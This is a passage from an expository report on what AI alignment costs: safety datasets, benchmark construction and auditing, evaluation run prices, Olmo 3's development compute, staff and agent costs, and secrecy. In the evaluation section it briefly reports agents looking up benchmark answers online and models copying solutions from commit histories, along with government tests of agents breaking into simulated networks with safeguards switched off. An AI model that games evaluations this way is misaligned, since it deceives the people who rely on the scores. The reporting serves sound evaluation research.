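Taxonomies are easier to reuse because they come with working tools. MLCommons publishes 12,000 practice prompts per language for AILuminate and keeps another 12,000 private for official tests. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) trained the first Llama Guard on just under 14,000 labelled prompts and answers, taking the prompts from Anthropic's published human data. They designed the model so that its list of categories is supplied in the input, which lets a team change a category by editing text. The team should still check the result, because the model was trained on more examples of the original categories than of any new one.

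It makes sense for most small teams to borrow a taxonomy, an open filter and open safety data, keep the few parts of a published policy that apply to their product, and spend their own money on the cases where they know more than OpenAI or Anthropic. For a pharmacy's assistant, a few hundred questions about doses that pharmacists have answered and debated would be more useful than another 100,000 general refusal examples. At the rate assumed above for a clinician, 300 such questions would cost $15,000.

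## Evaluation: building, running and trusting tests

A pharmacy could test its assistant on 100 of its 300 dose questions if it had kept them out of the training data. At $50 each, those 100 questions would have cost $5,000 to write, and asking the assistant all of them would cost less than a dollar. Someone would still have to find out whether a good score means the assistant gives customers safe advice, which could take more work than writing the questions.

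Published prices for evaluation usually cover only running a test. One run can cost from a few dollars to a few thousand for an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using software tools. Building the test often costs far more, and checking it can too. OpenAI reported serious faults in a leading coding test 18 months after publishing it.

### Building a test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring the answers. *BBQ* (2021), a test of social bias, is one of the few for which anyone has reported the labour involved. It covers nine social dimensions relevant to English speakers in the United States. For example, the model might read a passage about a grandfather and his grandson and be asked which of them struggled with a phone. It should answer that it can't tell unless the passage contains the answer, in which case it should give that answer even if it goes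 against the stereotype.

The researchers who built BBQ, a multiple-choice test, wrote the question sets themselves. According to Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023), eight people put in about two person-years of work over six months. At an assumed $150,000 per person-year, that work would cost about $300,000.

Part of the cost of building a test is writing questions that are later discarded. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google test of tasks that people find easy and some models get wrong, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The team wrote 1,575 prompts in 315 families of five. Four people tried one prompt from each family, and the team dropped 64 families because fewer than three of the four got it right. An audit for ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and similar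 faults removed another 115 families. The team then cut one prompt from each remaining family, which left 544 prompts, or one for about every 2.9 written.

The human trial probably took less work than the other parts. It produced 1,260 answers at a median of 1.5 minutes per question, or roughly 32 hours of answering.

Specialist tests cost more per item. At $150 an hour and an assumed half hour each, 1,000 physician-written rubrics like those in HealthBench would cost $75,000, not including the cost of checking them.

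Testing models on software engineering is expensive for a similar reason. In SWE-bench, a model receives a description of a fault in a real program and has to fix the code, and hidden unit tests check the fix. In 2024, OpenAI worked with software engineers to remove unsuitable problems. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. This took 5,097 reviews, or about ten per problem kept. If each review took an hour at $100, the reviewing would have cost about $510,000, but OpenAI has not published the hours or the pay.

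Anthropic found that models could write multiple-choice tests in minutes, compared with days or months for people, but its staff still had to check the questions.

### Running a test

Before a team can use somebody else's benchmark, an engineer has to make it work with the team's model. Anthropic found no working open-source version of BBQ, and one of its best engineers spent a full week implementing it. BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tests from more than 450 authors, was even harder to install and contained bugs, and Anthropic gave up on it.

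The Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), which Stanford researchers launched in 2022, spared developers this work. The researchers chose the tests and ran them on each company's model through its API. But Anthropic could wait months for results because the project relied on volunteer engineers. The researchers also prompted every model in the same format, while Claude was meant to be prompted in a different one, so Anthropic considered Claude's scores misleading.

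Most of these tests needed only a short text answer, whereas an agent may browse websites or edit code for hours. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks. Their 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000 in total, averaging $1.84 and about 115,000 tokens each. They also had to write software to run the attempts on hundreds of virtual machines at once, because running them one after another could take weeks.

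Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, breaks down the API fees for most of the leaderboard's tests. A run here means one agent trying every task, usually once:

| Test | Tasks | Median cost of a run | Highest cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web (web browsing) | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |
| SWE-bench Verified, short version (coding) | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| GAIA (research questions) | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
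| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | $67 | $625 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 45 | $66 | $510 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | $56 | $276 |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | $22 | $180 |

The medians add up to $790. The number of tasks doesn't predict the price well, because a typical USACO problem costs 18 cents and a typical SWE-bench problem costs $3.26.

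The model and its scaffold (the software that supplies its tools and controls its steps) matter at least as much. On Online Mind2Web, Kapoor and colleagues paid $1,577 for one combination of model and scaffold and $171 for another, though their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. They left Claude Opus 4.1 out of that test because they expected it to cost about $20,000, half as much as the rest of the project. Paying for a higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

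The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether agents can break into simulated company networks. The news site The Decoder reports that a 100-million-token attempt cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The choice of model can therefore determine whether the same test has a noticeable effect on a developer's budget.

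AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest network so far, which has stronger security controls than an earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps took five months to design, build and secure it. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, at a median cost of $429 and a median time of 42.6 hours. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a misconfiguration affected the test, so these are not the costs of attacking a real company.

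The 23 successful runs cost about $6,700 in total if each cost the median for its model. Building the network would have cost $375,000 in labour if six people on $150,000 a year had worked on it throughout the five months. AISI plans to test other developers' models, which will spread the building cost over more runs. But its chief executive had expected the test to remain useful for much longer, and it can't be used to rank strong models once they all pass it.

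### Repeated tries

Most of the leaderboard's figures come from one try per task, which can make an unreliable model look dependable. Kelly and colleagues asked each question six times and calculated how often a model would get it right on every one of four tries. If c of n recorded answers are correct, the chance that k answers drawn from them are all correct is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model that answers correctly five times out of six has a single-try accuracy of 83%. But only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four answers avoid the wrong one, so the chance of four correct answers is 33%. The chance of at least one correct answer in four is 100%.

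The researchers also required success on all four prompts in a family, which differ only in details such as names or layout. The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on single tries. When all 16 answers in a family had to be right, their average fell to 85.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed every time and half from prompts it failed only sometimes, a difference that a single try can't show.

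Six tries cost six times as much as one, and long reasoning multiplies that cost. At the settings the researchers tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon used an average of 1,838 reasoning tokens per answer, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen used 13,775. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens for both, the reasoning for the full test would cost $60 for Argon, which scored higher, and $450 for Hydrogen.

Lowering a model's reasoning setting saves money but changes what the developer is testing. With Gemini 4 Carbon, a lower setting cut the strict score on mathematical and rule-following tasks from 97.5% to 55.1%, but the score on vision tasks fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. A developer could therefore save money by using the lower setting for vision tasks, but not for mathematical and rule-following ones.

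### Tasks, tries and checkpoints

Developers also test their models during training, as the Olmo 3 team did, by saving checkpoints and comparing them. The cost is then

tasks × tries × checkpoints × price per try

Suppose a team tests 20 checkpoints on the 50 coding problems in the table, with five tries per problem. Those 5,000 tries would cost $16,300 at the median price of $3.26 each. Ndzomga reports prices for this test from 8 cents to $32 per try, so the total could range from $400 to $160,000. Even at the lowest price, the test would cost more than the final SFT run of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, which cost $384.

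A team can often leave out many of the tasks. How well a task separates stronger agents from weaker ones depends on p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of agents that solve it. This is 0.25 when half solve it, 0.09 when 90% do, and zero when all do. Ndzomga proposes keeping only tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents solved. This removed 44–70% of the tasks. Even with scaffolds that weren't used to select the tasks, the best selections ranked about 90% of pairs of agents in the same order as the full test.

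The shorter tests were much worse at predicting the actual scores. This hardly matters to a team choosing between two models, but it matters a lot to a developer who has promised extra safeguards above a certain score. The method also needs results from earlier agents, which a new test doesn't have. It failed on SciCode because only four tasks fell in the middle range.

The number of attempts can vary too. For some models, AISI averaged results on an earlier simulated network over 15 attempts up to 10 million tokens, but over only five up to 100 million. It has since released optstop, a tool that continues testing only where the estimate isn't yet precise enough.

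### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

People had carefully reviewed SWE-bench Verified, and developers routinely quoted scores on it when they released models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the company's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 tries. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

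In 35.5% of the audited problems, the unit tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function called get_annotation, a name the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description left out.

The audit focused on problems that were likely to be faulty, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the 500. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%. The best published score had reached 80.9%, which left little room to measure further improvement.

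Contamination raised scores at the same time. A benchmark is contaminated when a model has seen its questions or answers in training. OpenAI began to suspect this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one case the model's reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording for some problems, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number. Because the faults lowered scores and contamination raised them, nobody could work out a model's true ability from its published score.

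OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Five engineers reviewed each of them and judged 249 broken, while AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken.

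The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had weak tests that let an incomplete fix pass. The Decoder reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

At the assumed rate of $100 an hour, the engineers' first reviews would have cost at least $83,000 for SWE-bench Verified and $143,000 for SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI reports that agents now make such faults easier to find. But its own agents missed some faults that the engineers reported, so agents may be more useful for choosing what people should review than for replacing human review.

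Artificial Analysis switched to DeepSWE, which *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes as 113 problems written by people rather than taken from existing fixes. With so few problems, the margin of error for a model that solves half of them is about nine percentage points, so the test can't reliably separate two models that are five points apart. Epoch AI still runs 484 of the 500 problems in an older test, but labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

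Teams usually protect tests from leaks by keeping them secret. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their prompts and kept 432 private, so outsiders can't check most of them for faults, and other teams depend on Google for a full score.

### Misleading scores

Sound questions can still produce a misleading score. BBQ measures bias from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. Some of Anthropic's models scored 0, and the team was pleased until one of BBQ's developers, who worked at the company, asked whether the models were answering the questions. They weren't, and the team could have found this out with almost no effort if it had thought to count the unanswered questions.

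Small choices in running a test can change its result. Anthropic found that changing the answer labels from (A) to (1), or adding a space, could move accuracy by about 5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. A developer comparing two models could easily mistake a shift of that size for progress.

Evaluating agents also requires checking how they reached their answers. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the records of their runs and found agents looking up a benchmark's answers online. They also found that one scaffold for the customer-service test included real test questions in its worked examples. They had already paid for the runs and had to discard the results. Searching a few early records might have saved most of the money.

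Many developers use a model to judge open-ended answers. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, compared two judges, a Qwen model from Alibaba and a Gemma model from Google. Each judge ranked nine versions of each assistant by chat quality. The two judges' rankings had correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 for assistants with 1.7 billion parameters or more, but −0.27 for the 0.6-billion-parameter assistant, perhaps because its answers were too alike to rank. High agreement doesn't rule out a bias that both judges share.

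Grading is less subjective when the judge has the correct answer. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Gemini 3.1 Pro marked each response against a reference answer. Claude Fable 5.2 later reviewed the responses marked wrong and flagged only 3% as possibly correct, which suggests that the judge was rarely too harsh. The review didn't cover responses marked correct, so it couldn't show whether the judge had accepted wrong answers.

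People can also read too much into a correct score. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) warns policymakers about companies that test models on narrow tasks, such as multiple-choice science questions, and then make much broader claims. A high score on a medical exam, for example, would be weak evidence of how the pharmacy's assistant treats a worried customer who has already taken too many tablets.

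### When a cheap test costs more

Mahadik and colleagues also tested validation loss, which measures how well a model fits preference pairs held out of training. It is almost free to compute because it requires no new answers and no judge. They trained models of several sizes by DPO, varying the learning rate and the penalty strength β, and tested them on 11 benchmarks. The training and testing took about 11,849 GPU-hours, or $23,700 at $2 an hour.

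On a scale from 0 for the best available settings to 1 for the worst, choosing the settings with the lowest validation loss scored an average of 0.62 on the chat tests. For the smallest model, this method picked the worst settings. Such a mistake can waste the whole training stage. The worst settings left the 4-billion-parameter model below its level before DPO, and an answer from the best version would beat one from the worst about 84.5% of the time.

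The study also suggests that stopping weak training runs early is a safer way to save compute. Chat tests after 20–30% of a run already gave useful information about which settings would do best. Testing a smaller model instead was unreliable because the best settings changed with model size.

A simple rule helps to decide how much to spend. Suppose a cheap test leads to the wrong decision with probability p₁ and a more expensive one with probability p₂, and a wrong decision costs L. The expensive test is worth buying when

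(p₁ − p₂) × L > the difference in price

If the cheaper test has an error rate of 30% and the expensive one has an error rate of 10% but costs $5,000 more, the expensive test pays for itself once a mistake would cost more than $25,000. It saves an average of $100,000 for a team about to sign a $500,000 contract for preference data that would be useless if the decision were wrong. If a team is choosing settings for a $384 training run, the average saving is only $77, and the team would do better to repeat the run if it goes badly. Teams rarely know the error rates in advance, but they can estimate them by running both tests on a few decisions whose results they already know.

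The pharmacy's possible loss is much larger than its testing budget. Suppose its 100 test questions are a fair sample of what customers ask. An assistant that gives a dangerous answer to 1% of such questions would have a 37% chance of giving no dangerous answers on the test. With 300 questions, which would cost another $10,000, that chance falls to about 5%.

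## Experiments, computing and staff: the cost of finding a recipe

Even with good data, a clear policy and sound tests, a team may not know how to train its assistant. It has to decide how much mathematics and conversation to include, how far each training step should change the model (the learning rate), and which stages to run in which order. Theory gives little help, so developers train many versions and compare them. Development compute was 82% of the total for Olmo 3, whose developers published the fullest measurements.

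### Why one recipe takes so many runs

Testing four data mixtures at five learning rates, with three random seeds for each combination, takes 60 runs. If each run cost as much as Tülu 3's final SFT run, all 60 would cost about $23,000 for the 8-billion-parameter model and $384,000 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Tuning SFT and DPO together would take far more runs, because each promising SFT model would need its own set of DPO runs. A team can avoid this by choosing an SFT recipe before it starts tuning DPO, but it may miss a better combination.

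The order of the stages matters too. Olmo 3's developers trained their plain assistant on the reasoning model's SFT examples before training it on the assistant's own examples. According to Morrison and colleagues, this improved the assistant's mathematics and coding without making its answers longer.

For a new base model, Lambert recommends trying ten learning rates over a wide range, then more within the best part of that range, then several random seeds for the best few settings. He reports that the Tülu 3 team ran thousands of experiments and evaluations on models of about 7 billion parameters before it had a final model. He says finding a recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times as much computing as the last few runs.

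Noisy tests increase the number of runs needed. The Olmo 3 team tested 14 models three times each and found that scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, had a standard deviation of 1.48 points between repeat runs. The difference between two models tested once each has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.48, or 2.1 points, so a new data mixture that seems to add two points may have added nothing. Testing each model ten times would reduce that standard deviation to about 0.7 points but cost ten times as much. PopQA, the factual recall test, is much less noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.16.

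Training with a different random seed can produce a model that really is better, and repeated testing doesn't remove this variation. Teams therefore pay for several training runs and keep the best model.

Developers save money by searching with small models. Olmo 3's developers found their recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then applied it to the 32-billion-parameter one. For decisions about pretraining data they went down to a billion parameters or less, where a model may do no better than chance on a hard test whatever data it learned from. They therefore measured how much probability the model gave to the correct answer, in bits per byte:

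−log₂ p(correct answer) / length of the answer in bytes

Suppose the correct answer is 10 bytes long. A model trained on one mixture gives it a probability of 1 in 1,024, which is 1.0 bits per byte, and a model trained on another gives it 1 in 256, which is 0.8. Neither model is likely to produce the answer, but the lower figure suggests that the second mixture is better.

This works less well for training settings, since the best settings can change with model size, as Mahadik and colleagues found for DPO. The Olmo 3 team still had to try several learning rates on the large model.

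### Olmo 3's measured computing

Morrison and colleagues counted the GPU-hours for the reasoning and plain versions of both sizes of Olmo 3. The last column gives the cost at the Olmo 3 report's rate of $2 an hour.

| Stage | All GPU-hours | Final runs | Development share | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074,452 | 1,284,762 | 68.5% | $8.15 million |
| Late pretraining and data mixing | 2,481,054 | 62,183 | 97.5% | $4.96 million |
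| SFT | 299,635 | 21,293 | 92.9% | $0.60 million |
| DPO | 67,269 | 1,947 | 97.1% | $0.13 million |
| RL: updating the model | 503,049 | 35,605 | 92.9% | $1.01 million |
| RL: generating answers | 909,581 | 79,537 | 91.3% | $1.82 million |
| Total | 8,335,040 | 1,485,329 | 82.2% | $16.67 million |

The dollar figures are calculated from measured hours and depend on the rate used. The final runs together cost about $3.0 million, and the full computing bill was 5.6 times that.

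Post-training alone (SFT, DPO and RL) cost $3.56 million in total, 13 times the $277,000 spent on the final runs. Development therefore took about 12 times as much computing as the final runs, which is near the bottom of Lambert's range. Lambert was a core contributor to Olmo 3, so his range and this figure aren't independent.

The final DPO runs for all four assistants cost less than $4,000, but the trials that led to them cost about $131,000. Pretraining has the lowest share of spending on development because its final runs are very large and the team could do much of the search for a recipe on smaller models.

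Morrison's earlier study of the Allen Institute's models, which focused on pretraining, estimated that development used about half of the computing. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the number of stages. A project that only pretrains a model has one main cycle of trial and error, whereas Olmo 3 had at least six. Their explanation is plausible, though the later project was also larger and more ambitious.

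None of these figures includes synthetic data. The team used another 4.9 million GPU-hours on the Frontier supercomputer to write SFT and DPO examples and to find RL prompts of the right difficulty. These hours can't be added directly to the 8.34 million, because Frontier's AMD chips have two processing units each, which Morrison and colleagues count separately, and each unit draws about a third of the power of an H100. Generating the data produced an estimated 675 tonnes of carbon emissions, slightly more than the 647 tonnes from all the final runs. At a hypothetical rate of 50 cents an hour, it would add $2.4 million to the total cost.

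### The reasoning model's extra cost

The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's own post-training used 17 times as much energy as the plain assistant's. Most of the difference comes from RL with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes many answers for a program to check. The reasoning model's answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens and could run to 32,768. Generating them took 87% of the energy in its post-training.

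The gap in money is narrower. The processors that update the model were idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for new answers. An idle processor draws little power but costs as much to rent as a busy one. Measured in GPU-hours, the reasoning model took 13.5 times as much as the plain assistant, or $193,000 against $14,000. Both figures exclude the $36,000 SFT stage that the two models share. Including it for both lowers the ratio to 4.5.

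The extra RL raised the reasoning models' scores above those of the versions after DPO, by 8 to 13 points on tests of following instructions and by 5 to 6 points on tests of complex reasoning.

Engineers reduced costs by rewriting the RL software. One change let processors start a new answer as soon as another finished, instead of waiting for the longest answer in the batch, which avoided an estimated 54% waste. *Olmo 3* reports that the improvements together made RL four times faster. If all the RL work had run at the old speed, it would have cost about $8.5 million more. The actual saving is probably smaller, because some of the early trials may have used the slower software.

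### What the $2.75 million covers

The Olmo 3 report's figure of $2.75 million is close to the $3.0 million for all the final runs, but the two cover different things. The $3.0 million includes $521,000 for the 7-billion-parameter models and $14,000 for post-training only the plain 32-billion-parameter assistant. Without these, about $2.43 million remains for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

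The report gets $2.75 million for the same model by charging for all 1,024 processors in a cluster for 56 days. Pretraining used only half of them for the first nine and a half days. The other half, which may have been doing other work for the project during that time, accounts for $233,000 of the $318,000 difference. The rest could be testing, crashes and idle time, which may not be included in a count of training hours.

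The 56 days also include some searching for a recipe. For SFT, the team tried four learning rates at once, each on 256 processors for 36 hours, at a total cost of about $74,000. It then spent around 12 hours testing the results and merging models. Morrison and colleagues count two merged runs as final, so the other two presumably belong to development.

Testing a full set of DPO learning rates took about 18 hours of running time, with 64 processors for each run, but the work was spread over several days because the cluster was unstable. RL took about five days, including at least one lost to similar faults. A lost day on the full cluster costs $49,000.

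The $2.75 million is therefore a fair estimate of the cost of carefully applying a known recipe to one large model. It excludes the cost of finding the recipe, which accounts for most of the difference between $2.75 million and $16.7 million.

### Final runs at other developers

Moshi, a 7-billion-parameter model for spoken conversation from the French laboratory Kyutai, is one of the few other projects to have kept such detailed records. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) used Moshi's training logs to account for about 3 million GPU-hours, or $6 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

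The final runs took less than 4% of that total, while debugging and failed runs took almost 14%. Of 3,534 logged training runs, 1,472 failed, but only four of the failures used more than a year of one processor's time, so Kyutai evidently caught most failures early. Another 11% went to safety analyses and to comparisons meant to justify design choices in the published paper.

Moshi's final runs took a low share of its computing because its design was so new. Its text model was a fairly standard part, and the final run took 15.5% of the computing used for that model, close to Olmo 3's 17.8%. A team training an ordinary text assistant can expect a share closer to these than to 4%.

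Companies rarely publish training logs, so Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, worked from the accounts that MiniMax and Z.ai published when they went public. For Epoch AI, they estimated the cost of the two companies' released models with the formula

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

where utilisation is the share of a processor's peak speed that training achieves, and peak speed is in operations per second.

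Suppose a hypothetical model needs 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, on processors with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 25% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, training takes 3.4 million GPU-hours and costs $6.7 million. The cost rises to $11.2 million at 15% utilisation and falls to $4.8 million at 35%. Developers seldom report utilisation, so such estimates have wide margins of error.

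| Project | Share used by final runs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Moshi | Under 4% | Measured GPU-hours |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | Estimated spending |
| Z.ai, year to June 2025 | 12.3% | Disclosed total, estimated final runs |
| Olmo 3 | 17.8% | Measured GPU-hours, without synthetic data |
| MiniMax, year to September 2025 | 22.6% | Disclosed total, estimated final runs |

MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, but this is an underestimate because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo.

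The remaining 77–90% of the three companies' research computing includes trial and error for released models, but also synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released. The company figures also don't separate post-training from pretraining. They support the finding that final runs are a small part of computing costs, but only Olmo 3 shows this stage by stage for alignment.

Anthropic spends far more. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports a computing bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, of which less than a third is estimated to have gone to serving customers. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research computing for 13–20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

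If research took 60% of the half-year bill and the July share held throughout, safety work would have used about $320 million of computing in six months. Both conditions are assumptions, and one week is a small sample. Safety work also differs from alignment training, which mostly aims to make the assistant more useful.

### Staff

Computing figures leave out the cost of the people who design the experiments and fix the failed ones. Epoch AI's breakdown shows that MiniMax spent 34 cents on staff for every dollar of research computing and Z.ai spent 39 cents, with employees outside research included in both amounts. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* estimates that research staff account for 29–49% of the development cost of frontier models, including equity, which is a larger share than the two Chinese companies' figures imply.

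The Allen Institute hasn't published its staff costs for Olmo 3. Its report lists 67 authors, including 30 core contributors. If those 30 each spent a year on the project, at an assumed $250,000 per person, their work would have cost $7.5 million, a little under half the computing bill. The real figure could differ a lot, because some contributors were students or university staff and many probably had other projects.

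Lambert has tried to put data, staff and computing together. In Interconnects, he gave these guesses for the whole cost of post-training:

| Model | Guess | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, early 2023 | Far below $1 million | Instruction data only |
| Llama 2, 2023 | $10–20 million | 1.4 million comparisons, RL and safety work |
| Llama 3.1, 2024 | Over $50 million | Similar preference data, larger models, about 200 staff |
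| Tülu 3, 2024 | Over $1 million | No purchased human data |

He based these estimates mainly on headcount and data, and added that computing would raise them. The first three are informed guesses by an outsider, since he didn't work from Meta's accounts. He is better placed to judge Tülu 3, which he helped to lead.

The figure for Llama 3.1 may well be too low. At $250,000 each, 200 people cost $50 million a year before Meta buys any data or computing, and Lambert says the total could be much higher. If preference data cost about $8 million, his estimate for Llama 2, it made up at most 16% of the total, compared with 40–80% for Llama 2. If these guesses are right, staff replaced preference data as the main expense within about a year.

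Most of Tülu 3's total cost also went to things other than data and final SFT runs. The 70-billion-parameter model's SFT runs and GPT-4o's preference scores together cost about $29,000. Even allowing for RL and the 405-billion-parameter version, trials and salaries must account for much of the million dollars.

### Do AI agents reduce the cost?

Agents now write much of the code for these experiments and monitor the runs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since records began in January 2025, but OpenAI's supply of computing also grew during this period, so agents may not be responsible for all the extra experiments. OpenAI's staff say that agents are especially good at troubleshooting.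 Fewer researchers now come to several teams' help sessions, and one team has stopped holding them so that it can work on other improvements.

The agents themselves are expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of agent computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day. The work costs OpenAI less than these prices suggest, but an October entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the value of this usage has been doubling roughly every month.

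Making experiments cheaper can increase total spending if a team then runs more of them. Suppose an experiment takes $400 of computing and $1,000 of an engineer's time. If agents reduce the engineer's share to $200 and add $100 in fees, the cost halves to $700. A team that then runs three times as many experiments spends 50% more than before, although it also learns more. Morrison and colleagues expect that automated research could increase the computing spent on development in this way. For an RL run that uses $100,000 of computing, saving $700 on labour would reduce the total cost by less than 1%.

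Agents very likely make individual experiments cheaper, particularly small ones that need a lot of coding. No developer has published the cost of finding the same recipe with and without agents, so their effect on the cost of the whole search is unknown. At OpenAI, over half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's researchers also still choose which results to pursue, and the company expects computing to become a tighter limit as agents remove other bottlenecks.

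## Did secrecy slow research?

Finding a recipe takes much more computing than using one, so a developer who publishes a recipe can save other teams a lot of work. Many developers keep theirs private, and critics say this has slowed research. Their argument has four premises:

1. Developers withheld data and methods.
2. Outsiders could not work these out from the models.
3. Outsiders therefore repeated work or studied the wrong thing.
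4. Progress was slower than it would otherwise have been.

There is strong evidence that developers withheld data. It is much harder to show that this slowed research, because nobody can observe how research would have progressed if they had shared the data.

### What developers kept back

Researchers at Stanford and other universities regularly score AI companies on how much they disclose. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information about their main models, with one point for each kind disclosed. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024.

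Much of that fall may come from changes to the scorecard. The researchers kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. They also added four companies that scored 32 or less, and without them the average is about 49. But companies did become less cooperative. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025.

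Disclosure varied a lot by subject:

| Subject | Average share of points |
|---|---|
| Size, languages and other properties of the training data | 15% |
| Computing | 26% |
| How the company acquired its data | 31% |
| Rules for the model's behaviour | 67% |
| Rules for users | 69% |

Companies were fairly open about their rules and secretive about their data. Twelve points cover data acquisition, including where human-written data came from, what instructions the workers followed and how the company paid them. OpenAI earned one of the 12 and Anthropic three. None of the 13 companies disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

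Open-weight developers can be secretive too. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26. IBM, which scored 95, was the only company to release code for training its model. Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed what their models cost. IBM put its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at $10 million, including $2 million for post-training and related experiments.

Human preference data is especially hard to find. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Vendors' contracts often forbid publication, so a team that plans to release its data has to negotiate before it signs. Vendors probably forbid it because they can't keep selling work that a customer has put online for free.

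### What outsiders could work out

Anyone who can use a model can study its behaviour. Other teams copied ChatGPT's style from its answers and R1's reasoning from its written steps, without seeing either developer's training data. The training method is harder to recover because many procedures could produce similar answers.

More than a year after the InstructGPT paper, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* that the lack of open implementations had made alignment hard for outsiders to study, and that the cost of trial and error discouraged researchers from attempting reinforcement learning at all. PPO, the algorithm they used for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), was unstable and needed four models working together. After comparing many variants, they found that the most important factor was how they limited changes to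 the assistant during training. They released their code and reward models so that others could skip some of this work.

Even a well-documented project can be hard to reproduce. In 2020, OpenAI used human comparisons to train models to summarise Reddit posts, and released the data, the code and a trained model. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) chose to reproduce this project because summaries are short and easier to judge than an assistant's answers, but their paper, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, still lists 25 implementation details for reproducing it.

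Huang and colleagues could use the code to correct a small error in the original paper's formula for the reward model's starting weights, but they had to infer other details. OpenAI had trained on a million examples, but the dataset had only 116,722, so they guessed that OpenAI had gone through it about 8.6 times. They also suspected that OpenAI gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary without an end marker, because the reward model gave valid scores only at that marker.

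Even a minor coding choice could spoil the result. Developers add filler tokens to short texts to make every text in a batch the same length. Many use the end marker as filler, but the training code ignores filler, so it also ignores the real end marker and the model doesn't learn when to stop writing. Huang and colleagues avoided this by using a separate filler token. Their larger models eventually beat the one OpenAI had released.

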